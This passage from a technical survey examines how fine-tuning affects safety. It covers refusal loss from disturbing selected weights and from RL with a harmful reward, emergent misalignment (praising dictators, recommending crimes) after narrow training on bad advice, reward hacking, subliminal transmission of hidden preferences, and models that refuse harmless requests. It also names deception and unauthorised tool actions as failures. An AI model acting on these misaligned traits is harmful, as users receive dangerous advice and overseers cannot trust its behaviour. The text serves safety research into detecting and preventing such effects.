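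A model can also be adapted without changing its weights. *Refusal-Orthogonal Gated Editing for Safer Localized LLM Adaptation* describes a method that freezes a Llama chat model with 8 billion weights and learns sparse edits to its activations. The edits must stay at right angles to directions associated with refusal. The paper reports competitive accuracy on two question-answering tasks, and lower attack success than with either standard parameter-efficient fine-tuning or activation edits without this restriction. The second comparison suggests that freezing the weights is not enough by itself to preserve safety behaviour.

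### Refusal after RLVR and after SFT

If RL usually shifts a model's outputs less than SFT does, it might also damage refusal less. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) reports that RLVR improved reasoning while maintaining or improving safety on five adversarial benchmarks. In contrast, Xue and Mirzasoleiman cite earlier work in which SFT on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces made models substantially less safe.

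These findings agree, but they don't isolate the effect of the training method, since the models, data and length of training may all differ. *Retaining by Doing* makes a closer comparison. It starts SFT and GRPO from the same models and includes two safety datasets in its measure of forgetting. Average scores on that measure fell only slightly under GRPO, so a large drop in safety is unlikely unless a gain elsewhere offset it. They fell further under SFT, but the average also includes maths, so it's harder to tell how much of that drop was in safety.

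*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* also derives limits on how far safety can drift under a KL constraint, and conditions under which it doesn't degrade. The formula for the best distribution under a KL penalty suggests why such conditions could exist. Suppose a model answers a prompt safely 90% of the time, and half of its safe answers and half of its unsafe answers earn the reward. Training raises the probability of all rewarded answers by the same factor, so the unsafe share stays at 10%. If 80% of the unsafe answers earn the reward instead, the unsafe share rises to about 14% when β is 0.5.

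Rewarding correct maths answers does not normally favour unsafe ones, so there is good reason to expect little direct pressure against refusal. But changes learned on maths problems could still affect how the model responds to harmful requests.

RL does not protect refusal or other safety behaviour if the reward favours harmful behaviour. *Bait* (2026) reports that several concurrent studies found that RL with a harmful reward damaged safety more than SFT on harmful examples did, while the models kept their capabilities. RL's tendency to preserve other abilities is therefore not always good for safety, because a model that has lost its refusals is more dangerous if it remains competent.

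### Why the location matters more than the count

If refusal depends on a small share of the weights, developers might be able to freeze those weights and train the rest safely. But a very sparse update could then remove refusal if it changed those weights.

Experiments by Qi, Wu and colleagues support both conclusions. They disturbed 1% of the weights in the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 chat model. Attack success on HarmBench rose from 15.3% to 59.1% when they chose the weights with the highest safety scores, but only to 15.6% when they chose weights at random. The judge counted only full compliance as success, so the model with the higher rate probably hadn't just stopped producing sensible text. Both changes have a sparsity of 99%, so a developer can't tell from sparsity alone whether an update is safe.

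The same caution applies to methods that train the weights with the largest gradients on a new task. These methods select weights without testing whether refusal depends on them, so they could preserve refusal when training on one task and damage it when training on another.

Freezing the highest-scoring weights is not a complete solution either. The scores measure how sensitive safety is to small changes around the starting model, and a firmly trained refusal can look insensitive until the weights have moved some distance. SPA worked well over 1,000 steps, but a longer run could move the unfrozen weights beyond the range in which the scores are reliable. A mask designed for one architecture may also fail in another, because the important weights lie in different places. Qi, Wu and colleagues found many of them in the middle layers of standard models, but in later layers of mixture-of-experts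 models, which send each token through only some of their components.

### What refusal tests leave out

Almost all of these results come from asking a model for something harmful and checking whether it complies, so a model that refused every request would get a perfect score. In one experiment, Wang, Shi and colleagues added 5 to the logits of their 50 safety tokens each time a Qwen model generated a token, and attack success on another benchmark fell from 33.5% to 0.5%. But adding 5 to a token's logit multiplies its odds against an unchanged token by about 148, so the model might well have also refused harmless requests or answered them badly.

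Accuracy on maths or news classification can reveal some of this, but it is a poor substitute for testing harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. Without such tests, safety training could appear to succeed by making the model less useful to the people most likely to ask these questions.

Refusal is also only one part of alignment. A model can decline every request in HarmBench and still deceive its users, take unauthorised actions when given software tools, or show emergent misalignment after training on a narrow set of bad examples. Fine-tuning can also remove one trained safety behaviour while leaving another intact. A test containing only harmful requests would not have detected that Shen and colleagues' fully fine-tuned model had become worse at admitting ignorance.

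## Can a small or sparse update still change a model's behaviour broadly?

Fine-tuning on one narrow subject can change how a model answers questions on unrelated subjects, even when the update has few free parameters. Most of the evidence comes from low-rank rather than sparse updates.

### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025. As Nadaf recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), they fine-tuned an aligned model on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws, and it began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned only if it scored below 30 for alignment and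 at least 50 for coherence, a threshold that excluded gibberish.

The model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions the researchers had selected, and 6% of the time on 48 pre-registered questions. The 6% figure is probably the better estimate of how common the behaviour was.

The misalignment largely disappeared when the training prompts presented the same flawed code as material for a security course. So the code can't be the whole cause, and the model's response to the context must matter too.

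The effect doesn't appear reliably in every model. Nadaf cites a 2026 study by Schreiber and Goldstein that largely failed to reproduce it across open-weight models. When Nadaf trained a 14-billion-weight Qwen model on insecure code, it gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time. Training on the educational version instead led to misaligned answers 4.5% to 8.0% of the time, the reverse of the original pattern. Training on bad advice has a stronger effect. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) trained an 8-billion-weight Llama model on 5,900 examples of incorrect financial advice, and its misalignment rate on general questions rose from 0% to 40%.

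### Low-rank updates, not sparse ones

Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained their model with LoRA. Turner and colleagues also used LoRA to train the misaligned models that they released in 2025 and Nadaf studied. Each of those models was trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports. LoRA updates are low-rank but usually dense, so these experiments show that a low-dimensional update can change behaviour broadly, but not that a sparse one can.

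Low-rank updates can also give a model traits that have no visible connection to its training data. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, told a teacher model to love an animal and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed any output that mentioned the animal, then trained a copy of the original model on 7,500 of the lists with rank-8 LoRA. A Qwen model with 7 billion weights became, on average, 9.1 percentage points more likely to name that animal as a favourite. The effect varied a lot, and a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights showed no increase.

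The closest evidence on sparse updates is an experiment in which Qi, Wu and colleagues weakened refusal by disturbing 1% of a model's weights. But they chose those weights for their effect on safety, so the result doesn't show that ordinary narrow training would change the same ones. RL might provide a better test, since it often leaves most weights unchanged and researchers have reported emergent misalignment caused by reward hacking (earning reward without doing the intended task) during RL. Counting the changed weights in such a model would show whether a sparse update had been enough.

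### A persona the model already has

One explanation is that narrow training strengthens a character the model can already represent. Consistently bad advice suggests a reckless speaker, and a model that learns to answer as that speaker would be reckless on every topic. On this explanation, the educational framing would prevent the effect by giving an innocent reason for the bad code.

Nadaf looked for such a character in the 14-billion-weight Qwen model before any harmful fine-tuning. The model read the same answers twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as reckless and once after one that described the speaker as careful. Because the answers were identical, the difference in activations came from the description of the speaker. Nadaf summarised the differences as four directions for each of four subjects. The directions for different subjects had an average overlap of 0.513,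 on a scale where 1 means identical, compared with 0.0008 for random directions. About 82% of the shared part lay outside a similar set of directions for writing style.

Nadaf then removed these directions from the activations throughout a harmful fine-tuning run, and separately added them to the original model without any fine-tuning:

| Intervention | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Harmful fine-tuning alone | 27.7% |
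| With persona directions removed during training | 0.0% |
| With random directions removed during training | 27.5% |
| Original model with persona directions added, strongest usable dose | 45.4% |

This is good evidence that the directions can produce misalignment and that training normally uses them. But the model with the directions removed also stopped giving the bad advice it was trained on, and its score on that task fell from 0.902 to 0. The intervention may have removed the model's ability to portray any bad character, which would prevent misalignment without explaining why training on a narrow task changes behaviour broadly.

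Several other results were weak or null:

- Removing the directions from the weight gradients made no difference, with misalignment at 26.6% compared with 26.7%.
- Removing them from the activations of an already misaligned model eliminated only 36% of the misalignment.
- None of three attempts to edit the persona out of the weights after training worked. In one of them, the persona component made up only 0.3% of the total weight change.
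- The first training step on insecure code favoured misaligned answers more than the first step on its educational twin, but the difference was only about 7% of what the two had in common. A step on harmless chat pointed towards misalignment slightly more than either did.

Nadaf also concludes that spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more subjects makes misalignment worse, but the evidence is weak. Training on four subjects together produced 26.9% misaligned answers, compared with an average of 15.4% for one subject, but the difference was not statistically reliable. A more sensitive measure, based on the probability of misaligned answers, showed an extra effect from mixing subjects, but the effect reversed when Nadaf measured that probability relative to aligned answers.

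In *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, Giordani (2025) argues instead that harmful fine-tuning erodes earlier alignment training, so that the model returns to its pretrained behaviour. A misaligned Qwen model and its pretrained version assigned similar probabilities to one example of a harmful answer, while the aligned version assigned it a much lower probability. Giordani also reports that training on insecure code and training on the same code presented as educational often produce opposing gradients.

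The gradients may differ less than this result suggests, because Giordani subtracted the mean gradient before comparing directions. If the mean covers both datasets, nearly equal gradients of 101 and 99 become +1 and −1, which look like opposites. This would fit Nadaf's finding of a small difference on top of a large shared effect.

The two explanations could both be right. Pretraining might teach a model to represent reckless speakers, alignment training might make it unlikely to act like them, and harmful fine-tuning might undo the effect of alignment training. Nadaf extracted the persona only from the aligned model, so the experiment can't show which stage of training created it. Looking for the same directions in the pretrained model would help determine this.

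### How correcting one answer moves another

Narrow training can spread even in a model with nothing like a persona. Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, in *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, define spillover as the change in a model's predictions on inputs outside the fine-tuning set:

spillover = ½ · average of (new prediction − old prediction)²

Suppose a linear model has three weights, all equal to 1, and predicts the sum of each feature times its weight. Input A has features (1, 1, 0) and input B has features (0, 1, 1), so they share the second feature. The model predicts 2 for both. To make it predict 4 for A, gradient descent on A raises the first two weights by 1 each. This corrects A but also raises the prediction for B from 2 to 3, a spillover of 0.5 (B's change of 1 divided by A's change of 2).

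Other updates correct A just as well:

| Change to the three weights | Weights changed | L2 norm | Change in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1, +1, 0 (gradient descent) | 2 | 1.41 | +1 |
| +2, 0, 0 | 1 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 0, +2, 0 | 1 | 2.00 | +2 |
| +1.33, +0.67, −0.67 | 3 | 1.63 | 0 |

In this example, neither the sparsity nor the size of an update determines how much it changes B. Gradient descent finds the smallest update, but that update still moves B. Changing a single weight can leave B unchanged or move it twice as far as gradient descent does, while the update that changes all three weights leaves B unchanged.

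Making the gradient-descent update smaller reduces the spillover only because the model learns less. If a penalty on weight movement halves the update, the prediction for A rises only to 3, and the prediction for B still rises to 2.5.

Awasthi and colleagues prove a lower bound that also applies to nonlinear models, provided that fine-tuning moves the weights only a short way. In that case the update lies mostly along the gradients of the model's outputs on the training examples. They define an overlap, γ², as the smallest average squared change in predictions elsewhere that a step of length 1 in any of these directions can cause. If r is the size of the initial error and σ is the greatest sensitivity of the training outputs to the weights, then

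spillover ≥ c · γ² · r² / σ²

where c is a constant. In the example, γ² is 0.5, r is 2 and σ² is 2. With c = ½, the formula gives exactly 0.5.

The theorem doesn't yet explain emergent misalignment in language models. It assumes a squared-error loss and requires the number of training examples times the number of outputs to be far smaller than the number of weights. A language model has an output for every vocabulary token. With 6,000 answers of 100 tokens each and a vocabulary of 100,000, the product would be 60 billion, more than the number of weights in Nadaf's model. The bound also weakens as the training set grows, because γ² depends on the direction with the least overlap.

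Awasthi and colleagues tested the idea on linear models and small neural networks. They pretrained each model on two populations of artificial data, changed the labels of a few examples from one population, and measured how much predictions changed on the other. This spillover increased with the overlap between the populations. In one of the small networks, a penalty on weight movement made the updates much smaller, but spillover remained large where overlap was high.

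They also found more spillover when the second population lay further from the training examples, so distance doesn't protect unrelated inputs. But part of this result comes from the design, because they increased the distance by making the inputs larger. In a linear model, doubling an input doubles any change the update makes to its prediction.

Narrow fine-tuning can also change a language model's activations on unrelated text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 narrowly trained models, some of them misaligned. On the first few tokens of random web text, the average difference between the original and fine-tuned activations revealed the subject of the training. Adding a scaled-up version of that difference to a model's activations made the model write text resembling the training data.

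### An older result about hidden abilities

A small update can also make an ability seem to disappear without removing it. *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2024) studied this in small models trained on artificial tasks. In one experiment, a model learned to count the letter "a" in a string and was then trained to count "b". Every string in the new data had exactly one more "b" than "a", so the model could succeed by counting "a" and adding one.

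Jain and colleagues fine-tuned a model at a low learning rate. It appeared to have lost its original ability, but deleting just 5 to 15 neurons restored it. They call this kind of thin, local change a "wrapper". A higher learning rate sometimes altered the underlying computation too.

They found something similar in small models that write children's stories. Fine-tuning reduced the share of stories with plot twists to 12% in one model that had learned to write them. After 300 steps of training on twists again, the share rose to 81%. A control model that had never seen twists in pretraining also started at 12%, but reached only 44% in the same number of steps. The first model had evidently kept much of what it needed to write twists.

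These models are far simpler than current chat models, so the experiments can't show how much of today's safety training is a wrapper. But they illustrate why a model that refuses to do something may still be able to do it, and how a brief update that seems unrelated could bring the behaviour back.

### Keeping outputs close on alignment data

One can try to limit the spread by adding examples of good behaviour on other topics. In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues compared seven ways of using such examples. They trained an 8-billion-weight Qwen model to give harmful medical advice but tried to keep it aligned on everything else. Their roughly 300 examples of helpful, harmless answers didn't cover all the topics on which misalignment might appear.

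Mixing alignment examples into the training data didn't help, and slightly reduced alignment on general questions. Giving them more weight improved alignment, but the model then learned less of the medical task. The two best trade-offs came from DPO with pairs of aligned and misaligned answers, and from a KL penalty that kept the model's outputs on the alignment examples close to the original model's. With both methods, protecting alignment more strongly still made the model somewhat worse at the medical task.

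The penalty may work better than mixing because it uses the original model's probabilities for every possible next token. Ordinary training on 300 answers uses only the tokens in those answers, and the model can learn to reproduce them without staying aligned elsewhere.

The choice of alignment examples matters as much as the method. In a second experiment, Azarbal and colleagues trained a 2-billion-weight Gemma model on maths problems in which users always proposed correct answers. The model became better at maths but also more likely to agree with wrong answers, including on medicine and capital cities. Examples that corrected users about capital cities did little to prevent this agreement on the type of maths problem in the training data, where only corrections of that same type of problem worked.

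The linear example shows why a penalty on one set of prompts need not limit changes on another. Suppose we strongly penalise changes to the prediction for a third input, with features (1, 0, 0). The first weight can no longer move, so correcting A requires raising the second weight by 2. This raises the prediction for B by 2, twice as much as without the penalty. Penalising changes to the prediction for B instead gives the update in the table's last row, which corrects A without changing B's prediction.

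Azarbal and colleagues tried a related method, gradient projection, which removes the part of each training step that would affect the alignment examples. It gave the best trade-off in the maths experiment, though results varied widely across the six random seeds.

Mixing in other data can still be useful. The study of activation traces found that adding pretraining text mostly removed traces of the training subject, though it sometimes made the model learn its task less well. This doesn't contradict the medical result, because removing those traces is not the same as preventing misalignment.

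### Blocking chosen features

Ustaomeroglu and Qu's method, BLOCK-EM, limits activations instead of outputs. They used a sparse autoencoder to compare their misaligned Llama model with the original, and found features that had changed. They kept 20 features that could both cause misalignment in the original model and reduce it in the misaligned one. For a feature that rises with misalignment, the penalty is

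λ · max(0, new activation − original activation)²

The penalty applies only when the feature rises. It is computed on the answers in the fine-tuning data, not on separate alignment examples.

They penalised the features found in the financial data while training new models on six other kinds of bad advice or insecure code. At one setting of λ, misalignment on general questions fell by 93% on average. Incoherent answers became 2.72 percentage points more common, and performance on the training task fell by 4.14% in relative terms. These side effects are small, but the paper's abstract suggests there were none. Penalising randomly chosen features did not have the same effect.

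BLOCK-EM also gave a better trade-off than a KL penalty, but that comparison depends on the text used to compute the penalty. A penalty computed on bad advice directly opposes learning to give bad advice, while one computed on alignment examples does not.

Misalignment gradually returned when training continued for several passes through the data, even at high values of λ and even with all the later layers frozen. Ustaomeroglu and Qu then found new features in the same layer that could produce misalignment, which suggests that the model had learned another way to produce the same behaviour. Blocking the old and new features together kept misalignment lower.

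### A penalty that fades during training

Yanagisawa and colleagues used a KL penalty to stop students from picking up a teacher's hidden preferences. They applied it at full strength during the first of three passes through the data, then reduced it steadily to zero. The penalty covered only the answers in the fine-tuning data.

They tested this on five models trained on maths solutions from teachers that each had a favourite animal. The average probability of naming the teacher's favourite animal rose by 3.32 percentage points with ordinary training and by 0.85 points with the fading penalty. Maths accuracy rose by an average of 23.0 points with ordinary training and 22.2 points with the penalty. The difference was larger for the Llama model, which gained 7.3 points less in maths with the penalty.

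In another experiment, a small Qwen model learned from maths solutions written in French. Yanagisawa and colleagues then asked it questions in English and counted how often it answered in French, averaged over the course of training:

| KL penalty | Answers in French | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.5% | 29.3% |
| None | 74.6% | 59.1% |
| First pass, then fading | 5.5% | 51.8% |
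| First pass only | 7.3% | 56.4% |
| Constant | 4.3% | 38.2% |
| Rising steadily | 4.3% | 41.2% |
| Last pass only | 39.1% | 42.0% |

The steadily rising penalty prevented French answers as effectively as the early penalties did, but the model learned much less maths. Applying a penalty early seems to interfere less with learning the task, perhaps because the model can learn it freely later.

In these experiments, a penalty on maths solutions also limited changes on everyday questions, but this isn't guaranteed for other traits. Yanagisawa and colleagues tried to transmit misalignment in the same way but couldn't do it reliably, so they couldn't test whether a fading penalty would prevent it.
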